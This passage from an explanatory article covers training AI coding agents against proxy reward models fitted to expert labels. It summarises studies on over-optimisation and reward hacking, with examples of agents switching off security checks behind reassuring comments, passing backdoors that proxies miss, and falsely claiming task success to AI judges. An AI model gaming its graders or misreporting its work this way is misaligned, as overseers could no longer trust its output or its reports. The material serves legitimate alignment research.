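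Another limitation of the high-variance rule is that dividing by the mean favours samples with low scores. If the grades for two code changes both have a standard deviation of 1, but their means are 2 and 8, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.125. The engineers would mostly see changes that the proxy already scores badly, even though reinforcement learning mostly encourages changes that it scores well.

The high-disagreement rule finds the proxy's mistakes, but only after the expert has scored every sample in the pool. At ten minutes each, 100 samples take almost 17 hours, however few of them end up in the instructions. The rule therefore makes good use of existing labels but doesn't reduce the number the expert has to produce.

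Uncertainty is also a poor guide to hidden faults. The toy proxy that counts untested functions scores a fully tested but unsafe search box 8.5 every time, so the variance is zero. The high-variance rule would never choose that change for labelling, even though the proxy's score is badly wrong. Random selection would have some chance of including it.

### When almost every plan is bad

So far, most actions have been acceptable and the harmful ones rare. For very ambitious tasks, some alignment researchers expect the opposite. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a user called Raemon paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. They imagine asking an AI system for a plan to cure cancer. They argue that most possible plans fail, and that most of those that would work involve gaining power in ways that are bad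 for people. Someone who read the plans to reject the dangerous ones would have to get through a huge number before finding a good one.

One commenter on the post doubted that it matters much whether 1% of plans are good or only 0.00000001%. They argued that if people can tell good plans from bad ones, developers can fit a proxy to those judgements and train the planner against it. The commenter measured the difficulty of finding a good plan in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Finding one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits and finding one in ten billion takes about 33, a difference that didn't seem fundamental to the commenter.

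A critic replied that the experts might never find a plan to approve, which would leave the model with no approvals to learn from. If one plan in 10⁸ is acceptable and each takes ten hours to judge, finding one takes 10⁹ hours on average, or more than 100,000 years of continuous work.

The critic's figure of one in 10⁸, about 27 bits, doesn't match the original 0.00000001%, which is one in 10¹⁰, or 33 bits. The percent sign probably caused the mismatch. With the original figure, the first success would take about 11 million years, a hundred times as long as with the critic's, although the number of bits rises by less than seven. The two commenters were therefore measuring very different things.

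### Ways to learn before the first success

The first commenter answered that experts can rank plans as well as pass or fail them, so even plans that all fail can be used to train the planner towards the better ones. Christiano and colleagues used such rankings to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and people could rank its attempts long before it completed a backflip.

Suppose each round of ranking and training doubles the share of acceptable plans. If one plan in 10⁸ is acceptable at the start, 27 rounds are enough to make most plans acceptable, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. If the experts judge 100 plans per round at ten hours each, they need 27,000 hours, or about thirteen years' work for one person. Starting from one in 10¹⁰ takes about seven more rounds.

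This calculation assumes that a better-ranked plan is closer to an acceptable one, which is sometimes false. If someone is guessing a password, a wrong guess that shares most of its letters with the right one is as useless as any other. The critic gave the similar example of reversing a hash function, which scrambles data so that near misses give no clue to the original. Ranking presumably helps more with plans to cure cancer than with passwords, but less than with backflips. The critic agreed that it would help somewhat, but doubted that it would provide 33 bits in a reasonable time when each judgement takes ten hours.

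The first commenter also suggested that experts mark which part of a plan is at fault. If one step in a twenty-step plan is unacceptable, simply rejecting the plan doesn't identify that step. Marking it gives the planner log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about its location. The critic was more hopeful about this kind of detailed feedback, but was not hopeful that people would work out how to give it for such plans.

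A third suggestion was to have a very capable AI system use its general knowledge of people to predict which plans the experts would approve. This could work without any examples of approved plans, but the system would have to understand the experts well and report its predictions honestly. It would also reproduce the experts' mistakes.

The commenter conceded that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and estimated with 50% confidence that training would need between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. A comparison between two plans provides at most one bit. If every comparison required two new ten-hour reviews, 1,000 bits would take at least 20,000 hours and 100,000 bits would take at least 2 million. The commenter expected any obstacle beyond the first hundred bits to be a matter of engineering and cost, but that many hours of review could still make the method too expensive to use.

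### Bad plans with a common cause

The critic's other objection, which doesn't depend on the number of bits, is that picking out a planner's rare safe plans may not teach it to plan safely. A Go program might lose 99.999% of its games against an expert program. Picking out its rare wins doesn't give it the skill to win half its games, because it loses for a reason that affects every game. Similarly, the methods that make a planner's plans effective may also make them dangerous. An occasional safe plan would then be luck, and the planner couldn't reliably produce another.

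The first commenter proposed adding a penalty for disapproval to the planner's original objective and increasing the penalty until the planner took enough account of the experts. This shows how much performance the developers must give up for each gain in approval. The critic worried that they would have to give up a great deal.

Another commenter pointed out that experts also approve some bad plans by mistake. If they approve 1% of them, and there are 10⁸ bad plans for every good one, a million bad plans will pass for each good one. If every plan had to pass four independent checks, each with a 1% error rate, about one bad plan would pass for each good one, and a fifth check would reduce this to one for every hundred good ones. But different checks often miss the same things. If one bad plan in a thousand has a fault that none of the checks can detect, at least 100,000 bad plans will pass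 for each good one, however many checks there are.

The strength of the critic's case depends on the task. The figure of one in 10⁸ was only an illustration, and it is far too pessimistic for the coding agent, since most of its changes are acceptable. One participant noted that a claim about "most plans" means little until someone specifies how to sample the plans, and a trained model doesn't sample them at random from all possible plans. Another observed that the range of allowed actions matters, since a system that can only propose a chemical mixture to inject into a patient has fewer ways to gain power than one that can run a program on a server.

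Ten hours per plan is also too high an average, because experts could reject many bad plans quickly. But even at one minute per plan, 10⁸ plans would take 190 years of continuous work, so faster rejection wouldn't be enough without ranking or a proxy. The easiest assumption to reject is that experts can only pass or fail a plan.

The objection about a common cause is harder to answer, and it applies to the coding agent too. Suppose the agent writes code that pastes user input directly into database commands, because that is the shortest code that passes the tests. Unlike merely selecting the best changes, reinforcement learning can correct this habit, but only if some of the sampled changes handle the input safely. If none do, no ranking can reward the safe method, so the engineers have to write a safe example themselves.

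## Fitting a model that predicts the experts' judgements

Once the engineers have labelled a sample of the agent's changes, the developers must choose what kind of model to fit to the labels. The three main options differ in how much of an engineer's review they use.

A scalar proxy is a neural network that takes a code change as input and outputs a single number. The engineer only has to record a score or a choice, so if each review takes ten minutes, they can produce six labels an hour. But a whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits of information, and you can't tell from a score of 2 whether the change was slow, untidy or unsafe.

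A prompted proxy is an existing language model that developers instruct to grade code changes, without altering the model. The instructions can contain a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, or a few changes along with the engineers' assessments of them. An engineer could spend an hour writing a rubric with a rule that a change loses eight points if it puts user input straight into a database command. The proxy can then apply that rule to every change. However, she can only include criteria she can put into words.

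A fine-tuned proxy is a language model that developers train further on the engineers' written reasoning, so that it learns to write a similar assessment before giving a score. If writing out the reasoning adds five minutes to each review, an engineer produces four labels an hour instead of six, but each label comes with the reason for the verdict.

### Two tasks and a simulated expert

Ye and Benton tested all three kinds of proxy on two tasks. In the first, the policy was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote 1,000-word short stories on a suggested topic. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert. A researcher had to be able to carry out the plan in about a week without making further design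 decisions.

There were 500 story topics for training and 150 for testing, and for the plans, about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing, from programmes for new alignment researchers. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan and then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy started as a copy of the policy's own model, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert.

To find out how much there was to gain, they first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then expressed every other result as the performance gap recovered:

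(score after training − score before) / (score after direct expert training − score before).

A story-writing policy that gains about 14 points has therefore recovered 35% of the gap. Ye and Benton stopped direct expert training because the policy's outputs were becoming too alike, so its score at that point isn't a strict maximum.

The simplest proxy was the untuned model, given the expert's grading instructions. Training against it recovered 8% of the gap for stories, or about 3 points, and 39% for plans, or about 7 points. Even this used some expert labels, because the expert had to score the policy every 50 to 100 training steps to show when to stop training.

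### Improving the proxy's instructions

For the prompted proxies, the loop of training, stopping, relabelling and refitting ran as follows on the story task:

1. Collect the expert's assessments of new stories from the current policy.
2. Write 20 candidate rubrics, each based on ten assessed stories. Claude Opus wrote these too, in place of a human expert who sets down her own criteria.
3. Compare each rubric's scores with the expert's on 800 stories, and combine the three rubrics that agree with the expert best.
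4. Train the policy for 50 steps, averaging six grades for each story.
5. Have the expert score about 100 new stories. If the average has fallen by a standard deviation or more, return to step 1. Otherwise, return to step 4.

This procedure recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert samples, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Scores barely improved after the first rubric update. On the research plans, a similar procedure recovered about 35% with roughly 30 times fewer samples than direct training. But the untuned proxy had already recovered 39%, so the rubrics did not improve the result there.

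Five fully assessed examples in the instructions worked less well than a rubric. Some proxies built this way agreed closely with the expert at first, but over-optimisation began sooner. Giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 expert samples, but the same approach did not improve results on the plans.

Most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. If each assessment took an engineer ten minutes, the ten used to produce a rubric would take less than two hours, but the 800 used to compare rubrics would take 133 hours. Developers could save much of that time by testing rubrics less thoroughly, but they would risk choosing a bad one, since rubrics varied considerably in how well they matched the expert's judgements.

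### Training the proxy on written assessments

Fine-tuning worked better. Ye and Benton trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score itself. They updated the proxy at regular intervals.

| Task | Version | Expert samples at the start | Expert samples per update | Training steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
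| Stories | Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories | Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories | Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans | Heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans | Light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Compared with direct training, full recovery needed a third as many expert samples for stories and a tenth as many for plans. The lightest version for stories needed up to 20 times fewer. The two lighter versions for stories became unstable in later rounds, which Ye and Benton think better training settings might have prevented.

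If writing the assessments took no extra time, the five engineers could produce 6,000 labels at ten minutes each, which would cover the ultra-light version with two updates. At fifteen minutes each, they could produce 4,000, enough for the initial batch but not for a full update. The heavy version for stories would take more than 3,300 hours before training began.

The 500 labels in the original example might be too few for this method. On the story task, fine-tuning the proxy on a small number of assessments made it agree less with the expert than before. Agreement improved only with more data and repeated passes over it, so Ye and Benton recommend a large initial batch of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 samples. With only 500 labels, the engineers might do better to write a rubric.

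### What the scores leave out

To test whether the written reasoning mattered, Ye and Benton also trained a scalar proxy for the stories. It used as many expert samples as the heavy version but learned only from the scores. Each update brought it back into close agreement with the expert, but over-optimisation always resumed within 200 training steps. The ultra-light version, which started with less than a sixth as many samples but included the critiques, recovered about 80% of the gap.

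They then removed the expert's scores instead. The proxy read the expert's critique of a story, then wrote its own assessment and score. They discarded any assessment that mentioned having seen the critique and trained the proxy to produce the rest without seeing the critique. This worked as well as including the expert's scores, and both versions recovered about 80% of the gap with 3,000 initial samples and 1,500 per update.

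If this carries over to people, the engineers could stop deliberating over whether a change deserves a 6 or a 7 and spend the time describing what it does. But if an engineer writes only that a search is slow and exposes customer records, the proxy's training would determine how much the delay counts relative to the leak. To control that weighting herself, she would have to say how serious each fault is, even without giving a number.

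Labels on the policy's later work also made the proxy more useful. Ye and Benton trained new story-writing policies from scratch, each with the proxy from a different round. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not.

### Written reasons from people

An AI model wrote the critiques in these experiments, but other researchers have used critiques written by people. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* describes fine-tuning a 40-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 pieces of written human feedback. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* introduces a method that needs a small amount of written feedback during training and none afterwards, and demonstrates it on summarising text and writing programs.

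*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a proxy that learns only from verdicts can be unreliable even if it writes out its reasons. A proxy choosing between two answers can guess correctly half the time, so developers who reward every correct verdict also reward the bad reasoning behind lucky guesses. The paper compared several models' critiques with critiques people had written of the same pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose the right answer. The rate was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained as a judge.

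In one example, people preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution because the other contained errors. A model chose the same answer but wrote that both were factually correct. A proxy reviewing code could also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. It might prefer the safe search box because the variable names are clearer, and rewarding the correct verdict would strengthen that preference.

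As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose giving a proxy extra reward when its critique makes the same main points as the human one. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict with a poor critique, and 1 + λ for a right verdict with a good one, where λ is between 0 and 1. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave more accurate verdicts when trained this way than when rewarded for verdicts alone. A language model judged whether the two critiques matched. On 49 examples, the best model for this job agreed with human labels 92% of the time when it had the human critique to compare against, and 73% of the time when it did not.

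Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. They used it on pairs that had verdicts but no human critique, and updated it as the proxy changed. This worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, get more detail out of each human critique. They combined 12,000 pairs that had human critiques with 48,000 that had only verdicts. A helper model learned from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the proxy's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's quality is

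2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with three points matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or about 0.67. Correcting the incorrect point would raise the score to 8/9, and leaving it out would raise the score to 6/8. Getting a point wrong therefore lowers the score more than leaving it out.

When all of the proxy's attempts at a pair reached the wrong verdict, they all earned the same reward, so the proxy learned nothing from them. In such cases, Li and colleagues showed the proxy which points it had missed, without revealing the right answer, and let it try again. On seven benchmarks, their method consistently outperformed both training on verdicts alone and the method of Wang and colleagues. These benchmarks test how well a proxy judges answers that already exist, so they give limited evidence of how well it would judge the answers of a policy being trained against it.

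### When agreement with the expert leads to improvement

Developers would like to know whether a proxy is good enough before they spend a training run on it. Ye and Benton derive a simple test. Suppose the policy takes action a with probability π(a). The average expert score is then

J_exp = Σ π(a) R_exp(a).

Let A_pr(a) be the action's advantage under the proxy, here simply its proxy score minus the policy's average proxy score. Under their approximation, one training update changes each probability by

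Δπ(a) = η π(a) A_pr(a),

where η is a small step size. The change in the average expert score is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the expert's score for that action:

ΔJ_exp = Σ Δπ(a) R_exp(a) = η Σ π(a) A_pr(a) R_exp(a) = η E[R_exp A_pr].

Since the advantages average zero, E[R_exp A_pr] is the covariance of the two scores, so it is positive exactly when the proxy's and the expert's scores are positively correlated. This condition makes precise the premise, also described in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), that training against a good proxy should increase the true reward as well as the proxy reward.

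Suppose the agent has four equally likely ways to write the search box, and η is 0.04.

| Version | Expert score | Proxy score | Proxy advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and well tested | 9 | 7 | +2 | 25% | 27% |
| Safe but untidy | 8 | 5 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Crashes the server | 1 | 0 | −5 | 25% | 20% |
| Tidy but insecure | 2 | 8 | +3 | 25% | 28% |

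Here E[R_exp A_pr] = (9×2 + 8×0 − 1×5 + 2×3)/4 = 4.75, and multiplying by η gives 0.19. This matches the rise in the average expert score from 5 to 5.19 under the new probabilities. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.44, but the insecure version gains more probability than any other. The average improves only because the proxy also gives a low score to the version that crashes the server.

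If the developers repeat this update with the same proxy, the average expert score reaches about 5.5 after five updates and then falls towards 2. As the agent stops writing code that crashes, the proxy's ability to recognise such code contributes less to its correlation with the expert scores. If only the other three versions remained and were equally likely, the correlation would be −0.66. A correlation measured at the start is therefore a poor guide to how well the proxy matches the experts later in training.

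In the experiments, the expert's score sometimes fell even while the measured correlation was still positive. One reason is that the formula describes a single small step and treats each action's probability as changing independently. In a real network, making one action more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Ye and Benton therefore also tried an estimate based on the network's actual gradients. This multiplies the gradient of the average expert score by the actual change in the network's weights:

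ΔJ_exp ≈ ∇J_exp · Δθ.

This estimate doesn't assume that the probabilities change independently, but it was also too optimistic. At one point, the expert's score dropped sharply and the estimate predicted a much smaller drop, possibly because scores can collapse much faster than they rise. In these experiments, the policy sometimes began to write incoherent, invented or extremely long text, and the expert's scores fell suddenly.

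Correlation was still useful for choosing between proxies of the same type. Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start, for example, usually led to better policies. But measuring the correlation precisely took about 1,000 expert samples. For the engineers, that would be 167 hours of work, a sixth of their total time. A high correlation is also little evidence that a proxy can detect back doors. If only one change in a thousand contains a back door, a proxy can miss them all and still agree closely with the engineers on average.

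### What a simulated expert leaves untested

Ye and Benton acknowledge that an AI model is a simplified stand-in for a real expert. Some of the differences between a model and an engineer probably make their results better than a company could expect to get. They also ran each method only once or twice.

Claude Opus can assess the three-thousandth story as carefully as the first, but an engineer who has read code for four hours may get tired and start to skim. Her later labels would then contain more errors than her earlier ones, mostly about faults that take effort to find.

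The engineers will also disagree with one another, whereas the simulated expert was one model with one set of grading instructions, and its repeated scores for a story differed by only a few points. Those instructions stated many of the expert's preferences, such as a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings. The proxy received the same instructions, so it had a description of much of what the expert valued before it received any labels. The five engineers may never have written down their standards, and those standards may differ.

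Counting samples also leaves out much of the time that labelling takes. A language model can write a long report almost as easily as a score, but an engineer may need twice as long for the report. Engineers are also slow compared with the training run. The five engineers, each working four hours a day, would need twelve and a half working days to label a batch of 1,500 samples at ten minutes each.

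The hardest difference to assess is in what the expert and the proxy each fail to notice. On the research plans, the expert, proxy and policy were all Claude models, so they may have shared many habits and blind spots. That would make the expert's verdicts easier to predict than an engineer's. An engineer might know about an internal script that no model has seen, or overlook a kind of security hole that the proxy would recognise. If she overlooks one, fitting the proxy to her labels could teach it to ignore such holes.

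The experiments couldn't reveal such errors, because the expert's score was also the measure of success. If Claude Opus gave high marks to a plan with a hidden flaw, a policy that produced many such plans would appear to have improved.

### Human verdicts on computer use

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence based on human labels. It studies AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes through typed commands. A judge has to decide from the full record of an agent's run whether the agent completed its task.

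Six graduate students in computer science, all familiar with such agents, labelled the runs. Three of them independently read every screenshot, action and stated thought in each run and wrote down the reasons for their verdicts. If they disagreed, two senior researchers examined the run together and decided. The annotators counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had guessed it instead of finding it on the computer.

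The three annotators answered a yes-or-no question about whether an agent had finished, and they agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs. The senior reviewers examined the other 282, and the team discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per final label. A simulated expert with stable opinions doesn't reproduce the disagreement that careful people showed even on a yes-or-no question.

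Sun and colleagues then tested 27 AI models as judges. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the final human verdict 89.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was almost as accurate. Based on the rate of disagreement, a single annotator agreed with the majority of the three in about 92% of cases. This slightly overstates the annotators' accuracy, since each one's own vote counts towards the majority. The best AI judges were therefore nearly as accurate as a single trained student on ordinary cases.

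The judges did much worse on 284 difficult runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of these, which is no better than always answering "fail", because about 70% of the runs were failures. The average across all the judges was 52%.

In about two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted a task that the agent hadn't finished, often after the agent claimed to have completed it. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's account of its thoughts and actions, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 23% of their verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges saw affected accuracy by less than half a point. The judges relied heavily on what the agent had written, so a coding agent might earn a high score from a similar proxy by stating that its search box is secure.

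The annotators also rated whether each successful run had stuck to what the user wanted. An agent lost marks for minor side effects, such as briefly archiving an email it was only supposed to read. The judges were poor at predicting these ratings, which are close to judgements of impact. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 58.7% on an average that gave equal weight to runs with and without side effects. A judge that always gave the top rating would have scored 50%. These figures are rather uncertain because only 59 runs had such side effects.

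Sun and colleagues also built a cheaper judge. They collected about 320,000 verdicts from strong AI models and kept the runs on which those models almost all agreed. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the models' written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning aimed at false claims of success. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, and the share of failures it caught among the difficult runs rose from 14% to 58%. For a training run that needs 51,200 verdicts, they estimate that this judge would cost about $68, compared with $4,000 for Claude Opus 4.8.

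The people spent their 800 hours testing the judges, and none of their labels were used to train the cheap one. The five engineers could do something similar by having an AI model label most of the training data and using their own verdicts to measure its errors. But if all the AI judges overlooked a fault, the cheap judge would be trained on a confident label that was wrong. Using more judges wouldn't help much, because they tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best one alone.

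### A few expert labels on top of many cheap ones

Developers can instead train on cheap labels first and use the experts' labels to correct the result. Mallen and Belrose found that this mixture worked best at intermediate budgets. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which cheap labels are guaranteed to reduce the number of expert labels needed. Its example is a hospital with many student doctors and one experienced doctor. Two patients wake up every morning with a headache. A student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a blood test because the cause could be serious.

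The student's treatment is wrong, but he recognises that the two patients have the same problem. If he groups patients the same way the experienced doctor would, a model can learn the groups from his many prescriptions. It then needs only enough of her prescriptions to learn the right treatment for each group.

The proof requires four things:

- The student gives two patients the same treatment exactly when the experienced doctor would.
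- Every treatment she would choose is one that he sometimes chooses, even if he gives it to the wrong patients.
- A small number of quantities, D, is enough to describe the range of treatments.
- Patients whom he treats similarly never need very different treatments from her.

Under these conditions, developers can train a model on the student's choices, freeze most of it, and use the experienced doctor's choices to fit a small adapter that converts his treatments into hers. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of expert labels grows roughly like c^D, where c depends on the precision required. Without the student's data, the exponent is instead the number of quantities that describe a patient's request, which is much larger than D. If c were 10 in both cases, reducing the exponent from six to two would reduce this factor from a million to a hundred. The result is purely theoretical,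 and it assumes that there are enough cheap labels to learn the student's behaviour exactly.

The conditions also show when cheap labels won't help. If the student treats morning and evening headaches alike, the adapter receives the same input for both and can't prescribe different treatments, however many of the experienced doctor's prescriptions it learns from. Junior engineers could supply useful cheap labels on code if they notice that a change handles database commands unusually, even if they misjudge the danger. If they see no difference between the safe search box and the insecure one, the experts have to teach the model that distinction, and the developers have to use the experts' labels to train more than a small adapter.

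## How training drifts from the experts' judgement, and how to check it

Because the agent learns to produce whatever the proxy overrates, training can turn a rare mistake by the proxy into a common fault in the code. Suppose the agent writes four kinds of change, and the proxy is exactly right about three of them:

| Kind of change | Expert score | Proxy score | Share before training | Share after light training | Share after heavy training |
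|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and well tested | 8 | 8 | 50% | 77% | 48% |
| Sound but thinly tested | 6 | 6 | 30% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Broken | 2 | 2 | 19% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Switches off a security check, with a reassuring comment | 1 | 10 | 1% | 4% | 52% |
| Average expert score | | | 6.2 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Average proxy score | | | 6.3 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

The shares come from a common idealisation of reinforcement learning, which multiplies each kind's share by e^(b × proxy score) and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Here b is 0.5 for light training and 2 for heavy training.

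Before training, the proxy is wrong about one change in a hundred, so a random check of 50 changes would more likely than not find no errors. Light training helps because the agent stops writing broken code. Once almost none is left, the agent can raise its reward much further only by exploiting the proxy's one mistake.

### The law of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in the experts' place. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 of these comparisons, then trained GPT-3 models against the proxies. The gold score followed

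R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL.

R(d) is the policy's average gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations of that score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π₀(a)),

where π₀(a) is the probability of action a before training and π(a) its probability now. It is 0 for an unchanged policy. In the table above, it is 0.26 after light training and 2.0 after heavy training, so d is about 0.5 and 1.4.

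The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to measured scores. The gain per unit of distance, R/d, equals α when d is 1 and falls by β each time d grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. To find the peak, set the derivative α − β ln d − β to zero, which gives

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*.

If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.72, or a KL of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36 standard deviations. The gain falls to zero at d = 7.39. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had almost the same α but a lower β. With α still at 1 and β = 0.4, the peak moves to a KL of 20 and the gain there rises to 1.79 standard deviations.

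The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. A slightly different law, R(d) = d(α − βd), fitted the results of a simpler method called best-of-n, which produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose this law using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But with 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The law describes averages over many questions, so results for a single question can differ widely from it.

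Gao and colleagues attribute the shape of the curve mainly to two effects. One is random error in the proxy. If the proxy score is the expert's score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then only a fraction

Var(expert score) / (Var(expert score) + Var(noise))

of any unusually high proxy score is real. With standard deviations of 20 and 10, the fraction is 400/500, so a change that the proxy scores 50 points above average is on average 40 points above. The developers gain less than the proxy predicts, but this kind of noise never makes the expert's score fall.

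The fall comes from actions unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the labelled examples, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. More labels of the same kind reduce the noise, but developers need labels on the new kinds of action to correct this problem.

As in Ye and Benton's experiments, the simulated expert's score was correct by definition, so the results don't account for errors in the labels. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the law might not hold for models that could, which is a good reason not to use it to calculate how much training is safe for a 2026 agent.

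### How much training a set of labels can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the law to methods that train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate proxy. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula fitted them well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise followed by a fall than for the logarithm.

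Gao and colleagues couldn't find an equally clean rule for the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies did hardly better than chance, and going over the same comparisons four times didn't help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule. With M comparisons and a policy that may move at most a KL of K from its starting point, they prove that

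gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and p is the share of labelled actions that are relevant to a given task. A policy can reliably beat the average only by choosing actions that the labels give information about, and M comparisons cover at most 2M actions. The logarithm appears because the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

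With 500 comparisons, the gain is at most 3.7 standard deviations if every labelled action is relevant, and 2.2 if only 1% are. With 5,000 comparisons, the limits are 4.3 and 3.0. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing K in line with ln(pM), so ten times as many labels allow only about 2.3 more units of KL.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(ln M), which explained 95–99% of the variation between proxies. M and √M fitted far worse, but ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M) for the smallest proxy.

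These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels. The theory also assumes that scores are normally distributed, in which case a change would almost never do a thousand times more harm than a typical change does good.

### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the experts stop labelling. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, they trained agents on nine video games, using demonstrations by an expert player and comparisons between short clips of play. They kept collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model as each agent improved. Then they froze the finished reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

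The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The reward model's score rose while the game score collapsed. When the comparisons continued during training, the annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as the agent used it often. Performance still sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when the labels contained errors, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

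The result supports relabelling, but the annotators had an easy job. Most of the labels came from a program with access to the game's score, and each clip lasted under two seconds. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, which at ten minutes each would take the five engineers 1,133 hours in total, more than they have. An engineer also has to recognise an exploit before she can mark it down, and a back door is much harder to spot than a character who keeps walking into a wall.

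Human annotators sometimes made things worse by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agent then got stuck repeating those movements.

### Rubrics under training pressure

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and an AI grader decided which points an answer met. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

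To measure the graders' errors, they used a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. They tested the three panel models and the two graders against experts' pass-or-fail verdicts on about 3,200 rubric points each in medicine and science. The panel models scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, the measure used in the debate experiments on code, within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tasks. The strong grader scored 80 in both fields, and the weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

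On ordinary answers, then, only four to six points separated the two graders. Training made the difference much larger. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the rubric points that the training grader had just begun to credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Field | Weak grader, at first | Weak grader, at the end | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
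| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Under the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. HealthBench, an outside medical test, showed the same drift. The policy trained with the weak grader reached 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in much the same way.

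The weak grader made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. It gave credit for meeting part of a requirement, for things the answer only implied, and for content on roughly the right topic. A code grader could make the same mistakes if a rubric asked for a search box that checks its input and logs failed attempts, and the agent added only the logging.

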